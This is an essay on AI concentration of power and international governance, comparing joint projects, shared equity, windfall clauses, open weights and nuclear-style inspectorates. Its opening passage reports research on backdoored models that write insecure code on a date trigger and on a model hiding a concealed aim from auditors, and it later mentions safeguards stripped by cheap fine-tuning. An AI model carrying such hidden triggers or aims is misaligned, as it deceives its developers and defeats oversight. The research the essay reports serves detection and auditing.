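Researchers have built models with simple hidden behaviours and aims. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a concealed aim. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it. The fourth could only query the model, as a customer would,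 and failed. The concealed aim was much simpler than a plot to seize power, so these results are limited evidence of how a skilled conspirator would fare. But they suggest that an evaluator who can only query the finished model would struggle to rule out a secret loyalty.

The remaining danger is exclusive access to powerful capabilities, such as planning, hacking or weapons design. Mild versions already exist. For part of 2026, only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5, and only a small circle in two companies and a few government agencies knows which encryption methods have weakened. There is no sign that anyone has used either advantage to seize power. Still, someone plotting to do so would want the same kind of access that defenders get, so Davidson and colleagues want developers to share their best systems with several parties who can watch one another.

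A government is not automatically safer than a company. The United States was a democracy when it built the first atomic bombs, but Vice President Harry Truman learned of the Manhattan Project only after President Roosevelt died. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this example in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) to question whether a national AI project would stay under democratic control.

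### Whether competition would prevent it

While the leading companies remain so close, a good reply is that nobody has sole control. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, and they separately found weaknesses in current cryptography. If someone turned one company's models against the public, the other company's models could help defend against them.

Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its rival when its AI starts to make research ten times faster. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader will have done thirty months' worth of research at the old pace, or six months' worth if the speedup is the factor of two that METR estimated for Anthropic. The rival is still only three months behind in calendar time, so the lead is decisive only if the leader can do something irreversible in those three months.

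Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to reach superintelligence might automate nearly the whole economy and disarm other militaries without bloodshed, though it calls this speculative. Factories and chip plants take a long time to build, which makes such a sudden victory less likely, but hacking and persuasion need much less construction. Competition among American companies also doesn't restrain the American government, which can give orders to all of them.

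Other writers think close competition is itself the danger. Bostrom points out that a leading developer may need to pause to test safeguards, but will be reluctant to if a less careful rival is about to overtake it. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small example of the problem, since its competitors have not agreed to wait. A single project with a year's lead could wait for months and still be ahead.

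Dividing power among competitors makes tyranny less likely but may make a catastrophic accident more likely. People tend to want few developers if they mainly fear an AI nobody can control, and many if they mainly fear the humans in charge. Bostrom does not take a side. Much of the interest in joint projects comes from the hope of having one careful developer that no single country controls.

### A joint international project

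CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, exists because accelerators became too expensive for individual European countries. Its member states contribute according to national income and have one vote each. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sees a similar reason to share the cost of training frontier models, but thinks the comparison fails on security. A frontier model has military uses and is worth stealing, so its builders cannot publish everything. He considers a joint project between the United States and China neither feasible nor desirable.

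Intelsat, which the US and its allies founded in 1964 to own and run a global satellite network, had more commercial and strategic value. Members invested money, paid to use the satellites, earned a return and got free access to the technical information. COMSAT, a private company created under an act of Congress, managed the system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that this shows countries can share a strategically important technology. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the model in detail:

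| | Intelsat under its 1964 agreements | Forethought's design for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for votes | Use of the system, first estimated from telephone traffic | Share of equity |
| US share | 60.1% at first, never below 50.5% | 52% |
| Major decisions | US votes plus 12.5%, or plus 8.5% on some matters after 60 days | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founding members |
| Who builds the technology | Outside contractors | One or more AI companies under contract |
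| Rival projects | Members commit to a single global system | Members ban frontier training outside the project |

The 8.5 percent rule was a careful compromise. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay a budget or a launch but not block it permanently, and the US still needed some allies. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. The network covered the world by 1969, and the US accepted a 40 percent cap on its votes under agreements that took effect in 1973.

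The US gave up that control partly because it had expected its technical lead to shrink and wanted a quick deal while it was ahead. An AI leader might expect its lead to grow, and a promise to renegotiate later would then be worth much less because the leader would have little reason to keep it.

#### Who could stop the largest member

Forethought's design has nine founding members: the US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The US could decide most questions alone, but major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, deploying it or choosing its goals, would require a two-thirds vote. If votes simply followed equity, all nine founders together would have 67 percent, barely enough to pass one.

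The design includes technical protections intended to stop the US from ignoring a vote. Half of the data centres would be outside the US, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. Forethought adds that this depends on technical feasibility. The computers need usable weights to run the model, so the partners would also have to trust that the host could not copy them from the machines.

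Belfield's allied partnership would give the partners less say. He expects Washington to make the decisions after consulting its allies, as in the F-35 fighter programme, where countries share the cost and get different levels of access. He thinks allies could still influence the project by threatening to leave. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. But the threat is strongest before the project has the chips it needs. An ally that left after the project had built a superintelligence might lose its access without changing anything else.

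Belfield ranks the allied project above both a private and a national one for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, reducing rivalry and preventing misuse. He ranks it second for security and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements. The Manhattan Project gives some reason for caution about the allies' position, since Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists but the US denied them access to the bomb after the war.

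Countries outside the project would depend on its members' generosity. Forethought would reserve 10 percent of the equity for countries that agree not to train frontier models, and countries that refused would lose AI-related trade. Half of the reserved equity would be divided equally and half by population, so Zambia would get about 0.04 percent if around 195 countries took part. That might be worth a lot of money, but it wouldn't give Zambia a seat on the board, which requires more than 1 percent of the investment.

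Concentration of power is one of Forethought's main hesitations about the project, and the concern is justified. Belfield's proposal would eventually merge rival projects into the partnership and might allow the best chips to be sold only to it. If one faction captured the partnership, no comparable developer would be left to resist it. The partnership is safer than national control only if its members' vetoes and switches still work when the largest member wants to override them.

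### Shares in the companies that win

Bostrom would leave AI development with private companies and let people and governments worldwide buy shares in them. The companies would follow their host government's safety rules, and the host would promise not to nationalise them or force foreigners to sell. Wealthy and powerful people in many countries would then have a financial reason to defend the companies' independence, and rival states would have somewhat less reason to race or resort to sabotage. This is close to how things already work, so it would be much easier to adopt than a treaty. Bostrom says he does not hold the view with great conviction and is offering it for comparison.

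He defends its fairness using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to nearly 1, where one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. If the US nationalised AI and gave every American an equal stake, the 4.2 percent of humanity who live there would own all of it, and the coefficient would be about 0.96. Wide share ownership is therefore slightly more equal than an ideal American public project. But both figures are very high, and most people in Zambia would own nothing in either case.

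The comparison is less convincing for power than for money. Bostrom suggests, as an illustration, that some shares might carry one vote, others ten and others 1,000, with founders and other key parties getting the 1,000-vote shares. If founders held 1 percent of all shares, each with 1,000 votes, and every other share had one vote, the founders would have 91 percent of the votes. He says votes should ideally be spread widely too, but a company could adopt his structure without doing that.

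Shareholders can sell their shares, but that protects only their money, because the company's AI will still affect them. The host government would also keep a great deal of power. Even if a foreign pension fund had owned part of Anthropic in June 2026, Commerce's order would have cut its members off from Fable 5.

#### A public stake

Senator Bernie Sanders would go further with a bill imposing a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in shares to a public fund, Fortune (2026) reported. Sacks called the plan confiscation. Altman has discussed a voluntary alternative with Sanders, but according to The Next Web (2026), Sanders dismissed an offer of "5 per cent of our profits" as buying off the public.

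Knowledge Hub Media's *Public Ownership of Big AI* describes a fund that would hold shares in AI developers for the benefit of Americans. A seven-person independent commission would vote those shares. Those seven people could become the largest shareholders in three competing developers at once, which would be a considerable new concentration of power. The government would also profit from companies it is supposed to regulate.

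#### A promise to share extreme profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a contract in which a company agrees in advance to give away part of any profits large enough to be a noticeable share of the world economy. In the paper's illustrative version, the company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on the portion between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent on the portion between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that.

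Suppose the tuberculosis company one day makes a profit of $3 trillion in a year when world output is $120 trillion:

| Slice of profit | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| First $120 billion | 0% | $0 |
| Next $1,080 billion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| Last $1,800 billion | 20% | $360 billion |
| Total: $3,000 billion | 12.4% on average | $370.8 billion |

The payment would be about $45 each if it were divided equally among 8.2 billion people, slightly more than the price of a year of generic lenacapavir in Zambia. If it went only to the poorest tenth of humanity, they would get about $450 each. The company would keep more than $2.6 trillion before tax and all its control over the AI.

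Unlike a mission statement, the clause would give the organisation that receives and distributes the money the right to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American company law allows directors to sign it, because huge profits are unlikely, which keeps the expected cost low. This also means a company should sign early, because once a windfall looks likely, the promise becomes expensive and shareholders have more reason to object.

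Nobody has settled who would run the fund. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest elected managers, a role for international organisations, or a right for individuals to challenge its decisions in court. Whoever distributed the $370 billion a year would have enormous influence over poor countries, because the sum is well above the roughly $210 billion that rich countries' governments gave in foreign aid in 2024.

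### Publishing the weights

Supporters of open-weight models think that shares and board seats still leave people dependent on someone else's permission. If a developer publishes the weights, a hospital in Lusaka can run the model on its own or rented computers, adapt it to local languages and keep patients' data private, and no foreign government can switch off its copy. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that open release keeps power from concentrating in a few companies, and that large institutions with plenty of computing power could use the same models to hold off smaller bad actors. Jeremy Howard warned in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing would give a small group the power that safety rules are meant to restrain.

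The main objection to publishing a model's weights is misuse. A company can suspend a customer who asks for help with a weapon, but it cannot recall published weights. Users can also remove a model's misuse protections by training it a little more, as Gade and colleagues did with a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 (*BadLlama*, 2023). AISI's test of OpenAI's Astra models with their protections off gives some idea of what anyone could do if similar weights were public.

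Advocates reply that defenders would have the same tools and outnumber attackers, and that criminals can already jailbreak or steal closed models. OpenAI has said that it wants to open-source very capable models and that "the good will outweigh the bad by orders of magnitude", but it has not shown how it arrived at that ratio. The reply is fairly persuasive for software, because a defender can use the model to find a flaw and send out a fix within days. It is much weaker for biology, because someone could release a virus long before anyone had tested and manufactured a vaccine, even if both sides had the same model.

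One compromise is to keep new models closed until defenders have had time to prepare, then publish the weights. Users who can manage with an older model would still get some of the benefit. But this would do less to check a government or company that keeps the newest model, and a few months' lead might matter a great deal if AI research has accelerated.

Under open release, the developer decides only whether to publish the weights. After that, nobody can decide for everyone, and users can leave whenever they like and keep their copy. This would protect the Lusaka hospital from losing its model. But power would still be unequal, because running thousands of agents takes data centres that few organisations own. The hospital could not compete with a company that has gigawatts of computing power.

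### What Altman's warnings commit OpenAI to

OpenAI's leaders agree with much of this argument. In their June 2026 plan, Altman and Pachocki reject a future in which a few institutions "control most of the capability and most of the upside", and say that power should not be concentrated in a few companies, governments or individuals. The present situation already falls short of that standard, because only a handful of companies, including OpenAI, build frontier systems.

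The plan does not oblige OpenAI to give up any control. It sets no date for publishing weights, promises the public no share of profits, and gives outsiders no vote or veto. The plan's goal is a personal AGI for everyone, but OpenAI could withdraw access, and Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 when it went offline. In the plan, OpenAI supports an international body that could slow development, but does not say what it would do if governments failed to create one.

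OpenAI's charter, which is a little more specific, commits the company to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", but OpenAI decides what counts as undue. The company has taken some steps in the direction Altman describes. In August 2025 it released two open-weight models, though neither matched its best closed systems. When *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced the company's restructuring, the OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, so a charity would receive a large part of any windfall. But the restructuring also ended a limit on investors' returns, which for the first investors had been 100 times what they put in.

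OpenAI could turn the warnings into commitments without waiting for a treaty. It could sign a windfall contract with an independent fund, or let outside auditors search its models and training data for secret loyalties. It could also give several independent bodies access to its strongest internal models, so that its executives and the US government would never be the only ones able to use them. Outsiders could check whether it had done any of these things.

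## The case for an international inspectorate modelled on the nuclear agency

Other countries would depend less on a developer, its home government or a group of allies if they could send their own inspectors. Governments have done this with civilian nuclear technology since 1957 through the IAEA, and OpenAI's leaders have cited the agency as a model for AI since 2023. The IAEA has less power than many people assume, partly because a far more ambitious plan failed before it was founded.

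### The plan that failed in 1946

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State asked a committee under Dean Acheson to work out how the world could control atomic energy. The committee's consultants, who included the administrator David Lilienthal and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, first studied inspection and unanimously rejected relying on it alone. Most of the steps that produce reactor fuel also produce bomb material, so inspectors at a legal factory would have to judge what its operators intended. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive) estimates that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, and calls their likely motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". The consultants also expected an agency that only inspected to fall behind the science, and its staff could hardly look for methods they had never heard of.

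The consultants proposed that a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Countries could do safer work under licence. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, so nobody would have to judge what it was for. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no state could gain too much by seizing those on its soil. But *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that the line between safe and dangerous work relied partly on a technical mistake. The consultants believed that suppliers could "denature" nuclear fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb, which is impossible.

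Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which no country could veto in the Security Council, according to Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*. His plan would begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, and the United States would give up its bombs only later. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. He also wanted to keep the veto. In December ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American version. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council stopped the plan from going further.

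Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan had several problems, any of which might have made it fail. Every stage of a phased deal favoured one side. Monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet military secrets, and many American officials wanted to keep the bomb anyway. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's later judgement that Stalin would never have given it up. The same documents show that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, though only within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. By then both governments accepted inspection in principle but disagreed about who would disarm first and who could block a punishment.

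The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The world's stock of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

### The narrower bargain that followed

President Eisenhower revived the idea of an international agency in a much weaker form in 1953, and the IAEA opened in 1957. It promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons, but it does not own the mines or run the plants. At first it inspected only the facilities and materials that governments agreed to put under its supervision.

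The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which countries began signing in 1968, gave the agency most of its present work. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check all their nuclear material. In return they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. The countries with the most dangerous technology face the fewest compulsory checks. The five recognised powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) let the agency inspect only facilities they have volunteered. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* describes how India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, accept checks on specific items.

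### How safeguards work

A country under full safeguards declares its nuclear sites and material. Its plant operators keep accounts much as a warehouse does for its stock, and periodically measure what they actually have. They then calculate how much is missing:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a storage site starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should then hold 520 kg, so if the staff measure 517 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. With a typical measurement error of 2 kg, that gap could easily be chance. With a typical error of half a kilogram, the gap is six times the error and somebody has to explain it.

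This works best when material comes in separate items that inspectors can count, such as sealed fuel assemblies. Powders and liquids are harder to account for. A plant that processed 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1 percent could lose track of 80 kg. The IAEA therefore also seals containers, installs cameras and takes samples for laboratory analysis. According to Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), inspectors usually give between a day's and a week's notice of a routine visit, so these visits are seldom a surprise.

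Analysts at headquarters then compare what the country has reported with what the agency's inspectors and instruments have found, and with any other information, including news reports, trade data and tips from other governments. Krawec credits this cross-checking with making the system work. In 2025 inspectors spent more than 14,000 days at over 1,400 facilities, and the agency drew conclusions for 179 countries, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

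#### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA can't investigate every missing gram, so it plans its inspections around "significant quantities". Its safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough for a country to make a bomb. For uranium, the agency counts only uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises its share from 0.7 percent in natural uranium to a few percent for most reactors and about 90 percent for weapons.

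| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to make bomb components | Traditional detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Either material as a pure compound, such as an oxide | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
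| Low-enriched uranium (below 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Inspectors have to visit often enough to notice a diversion before the country can turn the material into a weapon. The agency estimates that this would take 7 to 10 days for material in metal form, if the country had already built and tested everything else it needed. But the agency's goal is to detect a diversion of metal within one month, so inspectors might notice too late.

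The quantities are also open to dispute, and the official threshold reflects what governments will fund as well as what a bomb requires. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for its own purposes. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and its members would have to pay for the extra inspections.

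### What the inspectors caught, and what happened next

The agency cannot punish anyone, but it reports violations to its member governments and the UN Security Council, as *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) emphasises. The agency's record includes failures of both detection and enforcement.

Before 1991, nuclear inspectors in Iraq missed a weapons programme. They regularly checked the declared material at Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear complex, and found it in order, while Iraq secretly developed equipment to enrich uranium, some of it in other buildings at the same complex. The inspectors had little practical ability to look beyond what Iraq had declared. They uncovered and dismantled the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the Security Council gave them sweeping rights of access. Few violators will be as easy to compel as a country that has just lost a war.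 In March 2003 the agency reported that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived the programme, but the United States and its allies invaded anyway.

After its failure in Iraq, the IAEA began reforms that led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, which countries can choose to sign. It requires them to report more, including research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment, and lets inspectors visit more places at short notice. A country must have a protocol in force before the agency can draw its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material there, declared or not, remains in peaceful use.

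North Korea shows the opposite failure: inspectors caught its lie about plutonium early, but governments did not stop it from building a bomb. It told the agency in 1992 that it had separated plutonium from reactor fuel only once, but laboratory analysis of inspectors' samples indicated several separations. The agency asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in 1993 the agency reported it to the Security Council. The council urged North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. An American deal froze the known plutonium programme in 1994, then collapsed in 2002 over suspicions of secret enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006, thirteen years after the agency's report.

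In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that the IAEA had not known about. Inspectors visited in 2008 and found uranium particles, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been an undeclared reactor. Its board referred Syria to the Security Council, which took no action. Bashar al-Assad's government never accepted an Additional Protocol. *EU Statement*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), describes recent contacts between Syria and the agency about Assad's nuclear activities as steps in the right direction.

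#### Iran

Iran has tested the system longest. Whistleblowers, not inspectors, exposed its secret nuclear programme in the early 2000s. Inspectors then established that Iran had broken its obligations, the Security Council imposed sanctions, and in 2015 Iran accepted a deal that capped enrichment at 3.67 percent and allowed extensive monitoring. Enforcement worked fairly well in this period, but in 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and restored American sanctions, although the agency had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the limits. Iran later far exceeded them.

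On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites, according to the agency's report, published by Tabnak as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Talks that autumn produced an agreement on inspections, but Iran cancelled it in November. A second war began in February 2026.

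Before the strikes, the agency's inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. They now have access only to the Bushehr power plant. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that they cannot determine the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium. At 60 percent enrichment, that stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The agency's traditional goal is to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, but by November 2026 nobody had checked this stock for about seventeen months. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) says the agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared the day before the bombing began.

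The agency can't rule out that Iran diverted the uranium, but it hasn't concluded that Iran did. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that in September the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The attacks may have destroyed a lot of equipment, but they also ended the monitoring that could have shown how much.

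### The chemical weapons inspectorate

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is in some ways a better model for AI. Its treaty, in force since 1997, lets no member keep the weapons. American and Russian plants are subject to the same rules as everyone else's, and inspectors routinely visit private chemical factories that make ordinary products. By 2023 they had verified the destruction of every stockpile members had declared, including those of the United States and Russia.

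A member that suspects another can also demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere on its territory, with as little as 12 hours' notice. In the treaty's first 25 years, no member did. Governments were apparently reluctant to make such a public accusation or to invite one in return.

The OPCW, which oversees the ban on chemical weapons, relies on the same enforcement powers as the IAEA. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but its forces later used chemical weapons again. Members suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, and Russia protected it from stronger measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Wasil points out that no official OPCW investigation followed.

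### OpenAI's proposal, from 2023 to 2026

Three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an AI counterpart to the nuclear agency in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). An international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, limit how widely they deployed a model, and set how securely they had to keep it. Companies could begin by adopting some of the requirements voluntarily, and individual governments could then make them compulsory. Smaller projects would be exempt, and each country would still decide matters such as what an AI should be allowed to say.

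The founders wanted a body that could limit the use of a model, whereas the IAEA cannot order a country to shut down an unsafe reactor. Their proposal was closer to an international regulator than an inspectorate, though they did not specify a threshold, membership or penalties.

Altman returned to the idea in New Delhi in February 2026. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) quotes him as expecting that the world "may need something like an IAEA" to coordinate on AI, and especially to respond rapidly when circumstances change. He also said that early versions of true superintelligence could be only a couple of years away. The IAEA opened four years after Eisenhower's speech, and agreeing the Additional Protocol took another four decades. If Altman's forecast is right, governments would have to build an AI agency much faster than they built the IAEA.

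### Which nuclear tools could carry over

Krawec sets aside whether the world should have an IAEA for AI and asks which parts of the nuclear agency's work could be useful for AI. The study covers 24 verification tools and considers how technically difficult each would be to adapt, whether countries would have to cooperate, who would want it, and how long it would take. It works through three examples in detail:

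| Nuclear tool | Possible AI version | Feasibility | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System | Public database of model releases, research, patents, leaks and chip shipments | High | Nobody's |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme | Developers publish more about compute, incidents, tests and audits | Medium | The developers' |
| Physical Inventory Listing | Confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low | Governments', to create a body that can demand it |

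The nuclear database searches the web for selected keywords, collects new material twice a day and labels each item by country and facility. An AI model ranks the items by relevance, and analysts confirm or discard them, which takes five minutes to an hour a day. Independent researchers could build something similar for AI with modest funding. It would help them notice a data centre that a company had not mentioned, or a safety report that contradicted an earlier one. They would have learned little from it about the unreleased prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

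Voluntary reports could describe what happens inside a company, but the company would decide what to include. Krawec suggests that governments could encourage fuller reports by threatening legislation. This seems plausible because companies usually prefer rules they write themselves.

The ratings measure how easily someone could introduce a tool soon, not how much it would reveal. Hardware inventories get the lowest rating of the three because no international body can demand them, yet they are the closest equivalent to the accounts that nuclear safeguards depend on. A group that adopted only the easy tools could monitor published information, as the nuclear agency does, but would lack the agency's inspections.

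### How far chips resemble uranium

The best argument for the analogy is that frontier training needs a scarce physical input. Brundage argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that computing supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones. The most advanced chips depend heavily on two companies, the chipmaker TSMC and its equipment supplier ASML, whereas nine countries have nuclear weapons. Chips are also separate objects that can carry serial numbers, so counting them should be more like counting fuel assemblies than weighing plutonium powder.

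Inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, but they have no comparable test for a chip, because the same hardware can train a dangerous model, answer customers' questions or predict the weather. They would therefore have to find out what the chips had been calculating, which could expose the developer's secrets.

Model weights are even harder to track. If a country diverts 8 kg of plutonium, its accounts may reveal the loss, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Defenders of the analogy rightly reply that weights are useless without chips, though running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Inspections at a day's notice would also be less effective for AI, because a day is too short to hide an enrichment plant and remove every trace of uranium but long enough to delete a file.

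An AI agency would also have to define a significant quantity of compute. If a treaty required inspection of any training run above 10²⁶ operations, a developer whose chips each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would need roughly 32,000 of them to reach the limit in 90 days. If better methods halved the compute needed for the same result every year, after five years the developer could train an equally capable model in 90 days with about 1,000 of those chips. The IAEA has used the same basic quantities for enriched uranium since 1980, because the physics of a bomb doesn't change. An AI agency would have to keep lowering its limit, and each reduction would bring more ordinary businesses under inspection.

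Zaidi and Dafoe add that private companies lead AI development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, and that AI is already used commercially throughout the economy. Private ownership is probably the lesser problem. The OPCW inspects private factories because their governments have agreed to let it in, and an AI treaty could work the same way. Widespread use is more serious, because a rule for everyone with AI chips would cover hospitals, banks and universities. OpenAI's founders tried to avoid this by exempting everything below a high threshold, but that works only while the threshold stays high.

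States may also be less willing to accept limits on AI than on nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that once a country can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security, but they see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's separate rules for nuclear and non-nuclear states would be an especially poor model for AI. The nuclear powers choose which of their facilities to open to inspectors. If the leading AI powers could do the same, inspectors would have full rights in countries such as Zambia but almost none in the United States or China, where most frontier models come from. The chemical weapons treaty is the better precedent on this point because it binds all its members equally.

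### What inspection is worth without enforcement

Wasil's main criticism is that an inspectorate can establish a violation but depends on powerful countries to act on it. Brundage, who favours an IAEA for AI, reached a similar conclusion during the bombing of Iran, observing that the bombing went ahead even though hardly anyone doubted the agency's main findings.

Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's uranium enrichment much more easily than they could tell whether its leaders had decided to build a bomb, and American and Israeli officials apparently disagreed about that. In AI, inspectors might be able to track the ten largest data centres but not the largest thousand. They might also miss a company's decision to switch off a safety feature that was slowing down its automated research. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a weapon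 to give governments time to respond, but Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system might take only hours or even seconds. He suggests that trustworthy AI auditors could help inspectors keep up, but nobody yet knows how well they would work, or who could persuade rival governments to trust the same ones.

Defenders can fairly reply that these are reasons to add to an inspectorate rather than do without one. Governments that don't know what a rival is doing tend to assume the worst. Brundage expects even hostile countries to share an interest in preventing AI from escaping human control or helping terrorists make biological weapons. If each could confirm that the others were taking basic precautions, none would have to abandon its own to keep up.

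The nuclear record offers some support for this model. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but more than sixty years later nine countries have them. Inspectors deserve only part of the credit, since American security guarantees also persuaded several allies not to build nuclear weapons. Still, a country that wants to reassure its neighbours needs an inspector they believe, and the IAEA has filled that role in most of the world.

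Wasil also argues that an AI agreement might only need to last for the 10, 30 or 50 years that researchers need to learn how to build superintelligence safely. That makes a treaty with imperfect compliance more worthwhile, provided the violations are small or slow enough for others to respond.

Iran's recent complaints suggest that inspections could also put a country's security at risk. Military action has followed the agency's findings twice in 18 months, and Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. A US reward of $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work has added to Iranian suspicions that inspectors might spy. A government asked to declare its AI data centres would have to consider that attackers could use the declaration as a list of targets, although satellites can already find the largest centres.

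## Lighter and stricter international designs

Governments that would refuse foreign inspectors in their data centres might still let foreigners assess their laws. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the search for a single global AI agency had faded by early 2024, and many people expected several overlapping bodies to share the work. Most of the bodies that governments and researchers have since founded or proposed would require less of a country than a nuclear-style inspectorate would, though a treaty banning the most advanced AI training would require much more.

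### Certifying governments instead of inspecting companies

In a *Foreign Affairs* essay of 3 December 2026, Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes an international body that would set safety standards for AI and certify the countries that meet them. It would not send inspectors into companies. Members would agree to trade AI technology only with countries that meet the standards. Trager thinks a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI development is unlikely for now, but that governments could set up a standards body within months. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) had already suggested that certification might require a country to restrict AI imports from uncertified countries and exports of specialised hardware to them.

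Trager's proposal follows the example of the bodies that set rules for aviation, shipping and finance. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) writes minimum safety rules for international flights, and its auditors examine each country's aviation authority rather than its airlines. ICAO can't ground a plane, but countries act on its findings. In 2015 its auditors reported serious weaknesses in the way Thailand certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea blocked new Thai flights, and the US barred Thai airlines from opening routes there until 2025.

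The International Maritime Organization (IMO) writes rules for ships, and the country where an owner registers a ship must enforce them. Owners can choose a lenient country, so port inspectors provide a second check by boarding visiting ships and detaining unsafe ones, wherever they are registered. An AI developer could also move to a country with lax rules, and the import restrictions in Trager's plan would then serve as the second check.

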